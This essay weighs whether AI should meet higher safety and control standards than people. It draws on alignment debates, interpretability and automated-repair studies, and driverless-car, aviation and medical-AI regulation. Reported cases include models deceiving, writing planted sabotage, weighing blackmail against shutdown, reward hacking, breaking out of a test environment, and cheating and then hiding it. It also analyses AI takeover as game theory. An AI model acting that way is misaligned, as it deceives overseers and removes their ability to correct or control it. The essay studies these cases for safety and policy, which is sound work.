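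A bank could test a model for sex discrimination by giving it the same borderline loan application 2,000 times, half with a man's name and half with a woman's, and with no memory of the earlier copies. If the model approved 620 of the men's applications and 560 of the women's, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A human loan officer would remember the earlier copies and quickly realize it was a test.

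Pope concedes that people have had thousands of years of practice at managing one another, and that they can assume more shared values with other people than with a machine. In 2023 he thought it plausible that AI was already about as controllable as a human.

### Why "apple" and not "banana"?

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, wanted people to stop arguing about whether a model is a "black box" or a "white box", and hoped everyone could accept two facts. Developers can see and adjust every weight in a language model, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. But if a model reliably answers a prompt with "apple", a satisfying explanation of why it didn't answer "banana" might take decades of work. Designers could probably explain much sooner why an aeroplane tended to pitch left in unusually low air pressure. *Quick takes on "AI is easy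 to control"* also treats having the weights as a reason for hope, but says that slow progress in understanding them has weakened it.

Byrnes's main technical objection is that the joint essay assumes future AI will be trained much like today's language models. He expects future systems to change their own weights as they work, as human brains do. Even reading a newspaper would make such a system slightly different from the one its developers tested, leaving their results open to question.

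Belrose replied that her argument requires only that developers can optimise the system directly, whatever its design. They could test how learning changes the system by letting it learn for a while in different surroundings. They could also interrupt its reasoning or return it to an earlier state. Byrnes later explained that he was thinking of how a person's values can change over years of work, whereas reading one newspaper would seldom change them.

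Belrose's answer is convincing for short periods. Testers could check what a week of learning does to a system, but they can't know what it will encounter over five years on the job. A model with fixed weights can have a milder form of this problem, because many AI agents keep notes and read them at the start of the next session. If a bank tests an agent before it has any notes, it hasn't tested how the agent behaves with a year's worth of them.

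Byrnes also doubted that an easy technical solution would be enough, because some people would not use it. They might be careless, curious, or want a more independent machine. Belrose answered that the 1 per cent estimate excluded misuse, and that good people have mostly kept dangerous people under control. That may be true, but a regulator has to consider how developers will vet their systems, as well as how they could.

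### Conduct that training never brings out

Gradient descent corrects only what affects the score. Suppose a model handles payments honestly in every training example but would steal from an unaudited account, and no example includes one. Weakening this tendency alone would not change the score, so the gradient would not push against it. Training might still weaken it by accident, since the same weights also affect other behavior, but nothing in the calculation ensures that it will.

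Belrose answers that gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well, and plain honesty is arguably simpler than honesty with a hidden exception. She also rejects the worry that training only teaches a model to play a nice character without adopting the character's goals. She says internalising a goal roughly means continuing to pursue it in new situations, and researchers already know a fair amount about how neural networks behave there.

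Experiments can therefore help settle the dispute, but access to the weights doesn't settle it. Mikhail Samin, in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, argues that experiments can't reveal every problem in advance, because a sufficiently clever system could tell a simulation from its first real chance to take over. Byrnes notes that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. But he suspects this is because the brain corrects desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent, so his example is weak evidence about language models.

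### Ten faults and 1,601 attempts at repair

Some of the best recent evidence for Belrose and Pope's view comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Working with Anthropic, they chose ten known faults, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, they picked a small model that another company or institute had published and had AI agents try to train the fault out of it.

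Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used the test questions or copied a stronger model's answers. The researchers also threw out methods that clearly damaged the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

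On each test, the score was the share of the distance to perfection that the training had covered:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that was honest in 60 per cent of cases before training and 94 per cent afterwards would score 85 per cent, because it gained 34 of a possible 40 percentage points. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and the researchers gave a method a combined score of zero if any one test showed no improvement. Anthropic reports that the best methods achieved between 26 and 96 per cent of the possible improvement, depending on the fault. These methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

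On deception, the agents averaged 85 per cent, while the proposals of six experienced human researchers averaged 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not test their ideas, whereas each of the agents' figures is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so more likely to reflect luck. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Still, no employer could try 150 courses of correction on a dishonest clerk in two days, returning him to his original state before each one.

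The study also illustrates the problem of new situations. When agents trained a model against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Using several different tests of the same fault produced a more general change, but that requires somebody to know about the fault and have several ways to measure it. Anthropic's blog used the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title is fairer because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous faults may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test, and they didn't check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

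An 85 per cent repair may not be good enough, because the model in the example would still deceive people in six cases out of 100. The agents also needed watching, since the researchers found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

Belrose and Pope's joint essay also claimed that each generation of controllable AI can help to control the next. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65 per cent of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect one. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72 per cent. Sonnet's result is impressive, but the early version had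 already received some safety training, and the researchers measured success with the same kind of audit on which Sonnet had been trying to raise the score. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that the chain depends on each model honestly trying its best to help with the next. A developer can't count on that if it has only used monitors and restrictions to stop a model from doing harm.

### Words the model doesn't write

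Unlike an interviewer, who can't look inside an applicant's head, AI developers can look inside a model, and they have become better at interpreting what they find. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one tool for this, the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens identifies the pattern of internal activity that, on average across 1,000 sample texts, makes the model more likely to use that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at a given moment, including many that the model never writes.

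These patterns help produce the answer. When researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Samin had argued that access to an AI's weights and activity doesn't let developers control what it thinks about. That now looks too strong for today's models, at least where researchers know which concept to look for.

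The lens can also reveal misconduct. Anthropic had trained one model to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests, when its output looked unremarkable, the active words included "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". An unmodified model showed no such words. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came across material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so, but "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything. When researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. As in Anthropic's 2025 audit of the same model, the suppression may have had other effects. Still, an employer cannot even attempt to test an applicant's honesty while preventing the applicant from suspecting a test.

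This is a real but incomplete advantage over interviews. The paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the lens as approximate and reports that it mostly misses concepts that need more than one unit of the model's vocabulary. The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The researchers in the sabotage experiment also knew what they had planted, so an auditor who finds no alarming words in an unfamiliar model has learned much less. The lens mainly helps with finding out what an AI is thinking, which Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, distinguish from the harder matter of finding out why.

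Developers could also make this evidence less reliable through training. The same researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Internal patterns linked to words such as "honest" then became active during its ordinary work, and its conduct improved. Suppressing those patterns largely reversed the improvement, so they did affect its conduct. But if developers routinely train models in ways that affect these patterns, a reassuring list of words may become weaker evidence, just as models' written reasoning did when OpenAI penalised them for writing down plans to cheat.

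### When developers didn't get what they wanted

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has collected cases in which access to the weights was not enough. According to MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, complained that rewriting the instructions didn't help because the problem lay deeper in the model. When the target server failed to start in an OpenAI hacking exercise, the o1 model broke into the software running the exercise and got the answer there. One programmer reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet apologised for cheating on a task and then cheated again where it was harder to spot.

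MIRI collected only failures, so its list can't show how common they are, and most of the cases involve models from 2024 and 2025. Some even count in favour of vetting, because tests caught the problem. Outside testers, for example, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 tried to write self-spreading programs and forged legal documents. The break-ins of 2026 are harder for Belrose and Pope to explain, because the models were recent and the companies that made them had full access to the weights and strong reasons to prevent break-ins.

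MIRI also cites jailbreaks, in which a user finds words that get a model to ignore its developer's rules. Pope doesn't accept these as evidence that AI is hard to control, because he argues that the user is controlling the model. He compares the contest between users and developers to a game of ping-pong, which doesn't show that the ball likes to change direction. This is a fair argument that jailbreaks don't show a model has aims of its own. But a bank that used a model as a guard would still need it to keep obeying the bank after a thief had spoken to it.

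### Inspecting engines and interviewing pilots

AI is easier to vet than a person for faults that someone can describe and measure. Developers can repeat a test, change one detail at a time and try many corrections. They can also confirm that the copy they sell has exactly the weights they tested, whereas an airline can't confirm that a pilot hasn't changed since last year's check.

People's behavior in untested situations is easier to predict than an AI's, because examiners know a great deal about human motives and that knowledge stays useful for decades. Independent opinions of people are also easier to get. A hospital can ring a surgeon's former colleagues, but it usually can't inspect the weights of a model it rents, so it depends on the developer's account. Publishing the weights lets outsiders inspect them, but also lets anyone train the safeguards away. Pope himself worries that controllable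 AI will concentrate power in governments and large companies, which is the same danger as in the imaginary coup.

Even if AI is easier to vet than a person, that doesn't justify a lower safety standard. Airlines can take an engine apart and X-ray its blades, but they can't inspect a pilot that closely. Regulators therefore expect more thorough inspections of engines, and they don't tolerate more engine failures. How much risk is tolerable depends on the harm and the benefits, and when tests are cheap and effective, it is more reasonable to require developers to run them. A developer who uses these tests well should get full credit for the results, including permission to deploy a system with a shorter track record than a surgeon's.

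Even on Belrose and Pope's own estimate of a 1 per cent chance of extinction, whether AI is safe enough still depends heavily on the standard. That risk just meets HSE's limit for any member of the public if it is spread over a century, but is five times the limit if it is spread over 20 years.

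## Do corporations, states and descendants support the objection?

HSE's limit governs what a chemical company's plant may do to its neighbours. But no regulator requires the company to prove, before it can exist, that its aims are acceptable or that people could always stop it. People who raise the control version of the double-standard objection ask why developers should have to prove these things about AI.

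### Would the same argument condemn companies?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, turned the comparison with companies into an argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace reduces the case for expecting catastrophe to three claims. The first is that superhuman AI systems, if people build them, will probably pursue goals. The second is that those goals will probably be very bad for people, because good goals are hard to specify and instil, and most goals give a system some reason to gather power. The third is that enough such systems together could take control of the future, suddenly or gradually.

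Grace then applies the same argument to corporations. Companies pursue goals because that is how they make money. A company that cares only about revenue could do great harm once it had enough influence, and a large one can already do things far beyond any individual. By the same reasoning, corporations should be about to take the future away from humanity, which hardly anyone believes, so the argument must be missing something. Grace suggests that the people who make up companies might rein them in, or that companies might not be clever or coherent enough. Anyone who relies on one of these differences, she says, has to add it to the case against AI and show that AI isn't limited in the same way.

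This claim is narrower than the usual objection. Grace still considers extinction from AI a reasonable concern, and only doubts that it is overwhelmingly likely. The neuroscientist Romain Brette goes further in *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*. He argues that autonomous human-made entities already cause exactly the risks that alarmists expect from AI, and calls the fear of evil AI an "anthropomorphic distraction". But even if these entities already cause such risks, AI could still add to them.

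AI safety researchers who answered Grace said the argument left out scale. A company employs a tiny part of humanity, its staff only partly share its aims, and it wastes much of their effort on coordination. It therefore has no clear way to become stronger than everyone else combined, whereas AI systems might. Yudkowsky has also argued that people scale badly, and doubted whether all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect. A 1999 chess game offers some support: Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted online for each move with advice from four young experts.

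Grace draws the opposite lesson from history. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The atomic bomb took about 100,000 people several years, even with von Neumann's help. Extra players add little in chess because it allows only one move at a time, but the work of building a bomb can be divided into thousands of jobs. To outdo a whole society, AI systems would have to be numerous as well as clever, and would have to work together better than people do. Grace thinks the amount of AI labour is an empirical question that the basic case leaves out.

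Coherence is harder to settle. Grace imagines an AI system that makes Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting well. It never considers manipulating everyone's brains, because it behaves like someone running a shop rather than pursuing profit by every possible means. Her critics reply that this works only for modest tasks. They argue that a system asked for something all of humanity has failed to achieve can succeed only by finding a route nobody has tried, and that many such routes involve gathering resources or deceiving people. They admit that they cannot say precisely how hard a task must be before this becomes dangerous.

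### Governments are the harder comparison

Corporations are also a favourable example for the objection. States are larger and stronger than companies, and do not let them keep nuclear weapons. A company may behave well partly because a state can punish it. Governments are better evidence of how powerful agents behave when they have no superior.

States have a much worse record. Several have built arsenals that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and have come close to using them by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Governments have also caused disasters in peacetime. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, the state took grain from starving villages. Most estimates of the death toll lie between 15 and 45 million. The defence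 minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao Zedong in 1959. Mao dismissed him, the party punished others who had doubts, and the famine continued.

No government has yet ruled the whole world or been permanent, and humanity has survived all of them. An objector can fairly cite this as evidence that humanity can survive powerful agents with bad aims. But it is poor evidence for premise 2, that societies are right to trust such agents without a guarantee, since someone who knew only the history of states might well advise against creating anything more powerful than a state.

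### LeCun's answer is the law

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for more than a decade, thinks societies already know how to handle powerful agents. In an Axios interview quoted by Gizmodo Australia, he was asked about a hypothetical hedge fund program that buys up food and then destroys the rest of the world's supply to maximise its returns. LeCun answered that most companies work for neither good nor evil but just maximise profits, and that rules and laws stop the economy from going haywire. "It will be the same thing for AI," he said, as The Mary Sue reported. Arguing with Yudkowsky on Twitter in April 2023, he cited corporate law as an example of how people already align superhuman entities with the common good. He added that, at worst, nobody would find a way to make the machines safe, and so nobody would deploy them.

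LeCun expects engineers to constrain machines' goals much as legislators constrain people's. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio asked him about Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off because it could then no longer fetch coffee. LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and rather incompetent to leave out a way of adding more later. He said education and laws provide such safeguards for humans. He still expects future systems to pursue objectives within built-in guardrails, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025).

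The comparison leaves out how those subject to a law respond to it. Companies lobby against rules that would cost them money, and a system that pursues a goal has a similar reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal. Russell's argument was about this reason, and it doesn't assume that the robot is greedy or loves power. Designers may be able to build a system that accepts changes, but its acceptance would then come from their design, so the law can't guarantee it.

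The East India Company shows how slowly law can work even on a company. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its army defeated the rulers of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the province's taxes. When famine struck four years later, the company waived very little of the land tax. Between one million and ten million people are estimated to have died. Many members of the British Parliament owned shares in the company. Parliament made its first serious attempt to regulate the company's rule in 1773, after the company had run out of money and asked for a loan. The Crown took over the company's territories in 1858, after a huge rebellion.

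British law brought the East India Company under control, but only 93 years after the company began taxing Bengal. This was possible because the British state remained stronger than the company. The law also served British voters and investors long before it helped Bengali farmers. Today's democracies regulate faster and listen to more people, as LeCun could reply, but they still usually ban a practice only after it has caused harm.

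LeCun's prediction that nobody would deploy an unsafe machine also depends on who would bear the loss. The AI researcher David Krueger argues that safety from extinction is a common good, so companies will supply too little of it. Suppose a company worth a trillion dollars plans to release a system with a 1 per cent chance of doing 100 trillion dollars' worth of damage. The expected damage is a trillion dollars, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only 10 billion. Even if courts worked perfectly, it would have no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, as LeCun would have predicted. But its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when nobody had yet decided to deploy anything.

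Some AI companies have tried to restrain themselves through their legal structure. OpenAI gave control to a non-profit board with no duty to maximise profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, recounts that ChatGPT then set off a commercial race, and that within months Microsoft had invested 10 billion dollars in the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board may have been wrong about Altman, but its legal authority had little force once the people the company depended on refused to accept it.

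### What else keeps institutions in check

Grace notes that even very bad people usually behave tolerably because it is in their interest. She thinks incentives would also restrain a more capable creature, but only if its values fell within a narrower range. How much narrower depends on whether the ordinary pressures on institutions would still work.

Mutual dependence is probably the strongest of these today. A company that killed its customers or a government that killed its taxpayers would ruin itself. AI systems rely on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a system with long-term aims would have the same reason for restraint. Grace adds that AI systems own nothing, can't vote and are viewed with suspicion, which makes it harder for them to gain power. Employers who can't check a system's values also have a commercial reason to prefer a person with good software. She points out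 that for nearly all human goals, taking over the universe would require far too much effort to be worth considering, and someone who expects AI to be different has to say how much less effort it would need.

These restraints would weaken as AI became more useful. Machines depend less on people with each job they take over in a power station or a chip factory. Customers will also give an assistant money and authority if that helps it serve them better. People could lose control in this way without anyone seizing anything. They could own the whole economy on paper and still find it increasingly hard to get what they wanted from it. Large companies already outwit their customers now and then, and so far the customers are still far better off than anyone in the Stone Age. An optimist can point to this, but it doesn't show that people would stay better off if the companies became much better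 at outwitting them.

Rivals also watch one another. LeCun has argued that a machine built only to stop a dangerous one would beat it if the two had similar computing power. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to find ways to trust one another and form a coalition that excludes people from the balance of power. Human rivals have sometimes cooperated in this way against outsiders. At the Berlin conference of 1884 and 1885, 14 competing powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Yet prosecutors and defence lawyers seldom conspire against their clients, even though they understand one another better than the clients understand either. The lawyers answer to judges and professional bodies that know the law as well as they do. People would need to remain comparably able to check what rival AI systems were agreeing on.

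Dissent inside an institution protects outsiders only while the institution needs the dissenters, and it needs them less as one model takes over the work of many people. This applies to companies too. Grace's first suggestion for why corporations have not destroyed the world was that they consist of people. If a company replaces most of its staff with AI agents, outsiders lose that protection, and the company's past good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of what it will do next.

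### Punishing something with nothing to lose

Lord Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, reportedly complained that a corporation has no soul to damn and no body to kick. The law can still penalise the people behind it, through fines that cost shareholders money and prison sentences for managers. When an AI system does harm that none of its makers intended or could reasonably have foreseen, a court may find nobody who deserves punishment. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The court can still make the developer pay, which gives the developer a reason to be careful but does not deter the system itself.

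A court could deter the system itself only by threatening something the system valued and expected to keep by behaving well. A pilot obeys the rules partly to protect decades of future flying, but a model that its developer will replace in four months, however well it behaves, has no comparable future to protect. Deleting one instance might not matter to the others if any of them could carry out an aim they all shared. Developers can penalise bad conduct in training, but this changes the system's dispositions instead of giving it a reason to comply, and OpenAI found that it can teach the system to hide what it is doing.

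In 2024, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving AI systems something to lose. They have in mind systems whose own long-term goals conflict with people's. People would have a reason to shut such a system down before it acted against them, and it would have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. The following payoffs are invented, with the AI's first in each pair.

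| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| AI attacks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people keep the peace, the AI gets 3 by attacking and 2 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as corporations already can. They think that only forbidding people to harm AI systems would achieve little, whereas these economic rights would let both sides profit from trade for years. Suppose trade is worth an extra 3 to each side as long as neither attacks. The top left box then becomes 5, 5, so an AI that expects peace would lose 2 by attacking. But an AI that expects an attack still does better to attack, and the same is true of people. Trade therefore makes a lasting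 peace possible, provided each side believes the other will keep the peace.

Such a peace would also depend on the AI being unlikely to win. Suppose a system can either trade, earning an expected one unit a year for 50 years, or try to seize 1,000 units and lose everything if it fails. Trading is worth 50 units, so attacking has the higher expected value once its chance of success exceeds 5 per cent. At even odds, the system would have to earn more than ten units a year to prefer trade. The proposal therefore suits systems that are useful but not yet very dangerous, and it would need constant revision as they improved.

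Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems property and legal rights also conflicts with one of Grace's reasons for optimism. She argues that lacking these rights helps keep AI systems weak. Granting them would give an AI more power to rebel, though also more reason not to. The East India Company is a warning here too, since it raised an army with money earned through its legal right to trade. A government that granted AI systems these rights could limit how much they own and what they buy, but each limit would also reduce what they stood to lose by rebelling.

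### Descendants with different values

The economist Robin Hanson also hopes that people can rely mainly on law. He wrote in 2009 that people should care less about whether future robots share their values than about whether humans and robots obey the same laws. Someone who retires abroad can live happily among neighbours with a different religion if the courts protect her savings.

His better-known argument concerns descendants. Human values have changed greatly over the centuries, and many of our ancestors would be appalled by how we live. Values will presumably keep changing, perhaps faster as the economy grows faster. People alive today will therefore lose control of the future to descendants whose values they would dislike, even if nobody ever builds advanced AI. Hanson regards AI systems as descendants too, since people make them and train them on human culture. He concludes that much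 of the fear of AI is a fear of change and of minds unlike one's own, and that people would be ashamed to express the same fear about their grandchildren.

Like the others, this argument can be reversed. Someone who learns that her great-grandchildren may come to value cruelty has a second thing to worry about, and no less reason to worry about AI. Hanson himself has since warned that modern cultures may be drifting towards habits that harm them, such as having too few children. Most people accept slow change partly because they can't prevent it, whereas developers can choose not to build an AI system.

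In a 2024 series of essays, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith presents Hanson's argument as an accusation that people who fear AI treat it as an alien "other", much as people have treated foreigners. He takes the danger of that attitude seriously, but answers that many of those people would gladly share the world with very strange minds if those minds were decent. They fear that AI systems will kill them, or will fill the future with something worthless such as paper clips. Grandchildren normally inherit after their grandparents die of old age, and it would not be prejudice to fear grandchildren who planned to murder their grandparents.

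Hanson can reply that violence needs its own explanation, and that good laws might prevent it. But those who fear AI often expect a terrible future even without violence, because they think human values are fragile, so that a small difference from them becomes a vast one once a powerful agent reshapes everything. Carlsmith concedes that this reasoning also applies to other people, since their values differ from ours and would probably still differ after long reflection. Anyone convinced by the argument should therefore also fear giving unlimited power to another human being.

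How far the concession applies depends on the kind of difference, because leaving out a value entirely can do far more harm than weighting it slightly wrong. Suppose a good life needs both friendship and art, and its value is the share of resources spent on one multiplied by the share spent on the other. An equal split is best and gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A ruler who thinks friendship slightly more important might split resources 55 to 45, which gives 0.2475, or 99 per cent of the best possible. A ruler who has no interest in art spends everything on friendship, which gives zero.

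Grace thinks that AI systems trained on human examples would mostly make small errors. She says Yudkowsky's examples of fragile values involve leaving out a whole component, such as boredom, which is a mistake people make when writing a list from memory. Image generators, which learn from examples, almost never leave the nose off a face. Her critics answer that generating a typical face is different from searching for the most face-like image possible, which tends to produce something that isn't a face. They also expect larger errors from training on human approval, because a system could learn to value what looks good to people over what is good. Such a system would behave well in most situations but tamper with cameras when that was the easiest way to make things look good.

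Human descendants probably differ from their ancestors mainly in how much weight they give to shared values. A medieval monk and a modern engineer would disagree about God, sex and obedience, but both would recognise friendship, pain and love for a child. Parents pass on these shared values without having to specify them, because children are born with brains much like their own. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing but do not inherit such a brain, and nobody knows how much of the resemblance between generations depends on inheriting one.

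## What standards do law and the public apply now?

Machines already do some jobs for which people need a licence, so regulators can't wait for someone to settle how alike people and AI systems are. The rules for those jobs are evidence of whether a double standard exists in practice and, if so, whether it favours people or machines.

### Careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The draft statement in the Department for Transport's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, sets the minimum at that level. The trade association techUK supports this choice and notes in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that Parliament must still approve the final version. The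 insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects ministers to present it in 2027. Until then, London's new robotaxis carry a safety driver, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out that the phrase is also the legal benchmark for human driving, so people and machines formally face the same standard. That standard is well above the average driver's performance, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Courts judge negligence in a similar way, by the conduct expected of a "reasonable person", who is not the average person and would never text at the wheel. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, proposes that AI developers aim for this standard.

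The law holds human drivers and driverless cars to this same standard, but it sets stricter rules for the cars. A driverless car's maker has to show that the car drives carefully before it may drive on its own. A person passes one driving test, usually when young, and may then drive carelessly for years before the police or a crash reveals it.

Some people want an even higher standard. Several respondents told the Department for Transport that "careful and competent" was unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. The department answered that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that asking for one would delay cars that could save lives.

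The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results soon, police forces have had problems recording collisions, and a collision rate becomes known only after the cars are on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That inference is less secure for a machine than for a person. The draft principles don't require a car's decisions to be explainable, because the department thinks other parts of the regulations can deal with explainability better.

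A footnote in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests that makers of fully automated vehicles could aim for no more than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. Officials based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. A manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable service. The EU's figure is therefore another comparison of machines with people. It is also close to the limit on fatal accidents behind the 1% rule for pilots.

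At 25 miles an hour, the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used comes to about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours, so a car that met the EU's figure on those roads would be nearly three times as safe as the average driver. This would be hard to verify, because by the rule of three a maker would need 30 million hours without a death. EU rules have limited registrations of each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 a year, and 1,500 vehicles working 12 hours a day would take more than four and a half years to reach that total. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) does not change the footnote but starts to lift the registration limit, beginning with cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres an hour.

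International rules are moving towards the safety case, which Dalrymple and colleagues want from AI developers. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and road trials. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says a companion text sets no single pass mark. The drafts rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. Human drivers do not have to supply any of this evidence of safety, though a bus company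 has to supply some of it.

### A computer rather than a co-pilot

America's aviation regulator, the FAA, has advised against the objectors' favourite comparison, between AI and a pilot. Its roadmap for AI safety lists "Avoid personification" as a guiding principle, alongside using existing rules and introducing AI in small steps (FAA, 2024). Halldale's *Sorry Siri, Apologies Alexa, You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* quotes the reasoning: "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human." According to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, designers have to separate the responsibilities they give to people from the requirements they set for machines.

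This principle puts AI in the same class as an engine or an autopilot. An AI system would not take a pilot's exams, and its maker could not answer questions about its reliability by saying that pilots make mistakes too. The distinction is also useful in practice, because if everyone in a cockpit thinks of the software as a colleague, it may be unclear who was responsible for noticing that it was wrong.

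But the FAA also says that the industry has no method yet for assuring the safety of AI, according to Urban Air Mobility News' *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance opens door to collaboration*. Traditional certification assumes a designer who can explain every part of the system, and a trained neural network has no such designer. So for now, an AI system that flew an airliner would face a standard it couldn't meet, which is the closest current practice comes to the double standard that objectors describe. The FAA varies its demands according to how much risk the public accepts in each kind of flying. It demands the most of scheduled passenger flights, whether a person or a machine is at the controls.

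### Licences for medical software

Some doctors and lawyers want regulators to treat medical AI more like a person. In 2025 the physician Eric Bressman and his co-authors proposed licensing clinical AI much as American states license clinicians. Regulators normally approve medical software as a device with a stated purpose, which suits a program that looks for tumours in X-rays. This approach suits a general model less well, because the model can discuss any symptom and its developer may change it every few months. A licence could limit the model to certain kinds of work, require a period under supervision, and let a board suspend it.

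A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would combine the two approaches by allowing an AI system to prescribe drugs if the Food and Drug Administration had cleared it as a product and the state had authorised it to prescribe. The combination makes sense, because an exam designed for people can miss faults that people rarely have, and a one-off product test is weak evidence of how a system will perform over years of practice.

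In January 2026, Utah began a live trial that allows an AI system made by the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines without a doctor approving each one. The system can't start a new treatment or renew drugs with a high risk of abuse. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system works by itself.

If all 250 renewals in a class are correct, the rule of three shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.2 per cent. An American doctor usually trains under supervision for at least three years after medical school, so Utah requires much less experience of the machine, but it also lets the machine do much less. The company told regulators that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care cases. That is encouraging, but choosing a treatment for a new complaint is different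 from noticing that a patient should stop taking an existing drug. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a doctor has already chosen the drug and a pharmacist may still catch a mistake.

### Better than a soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that an autonomous weapon should have to behave better than human soldiers in war, but not perfectly. A robot doesn't need to fire first to protect itself, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily.

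These figures are good evidence that soldiers do not reliably obey the laws of war, but they do not show that a machine would do better. The survey recorded attitudes and admissions, and nobody has a trustworthy rate of unlawful killings per battle for either soldiers or autonomous weapons. Waymo can compare its crashes with police records, but an army trying to apply Arkin's test would have no such records.

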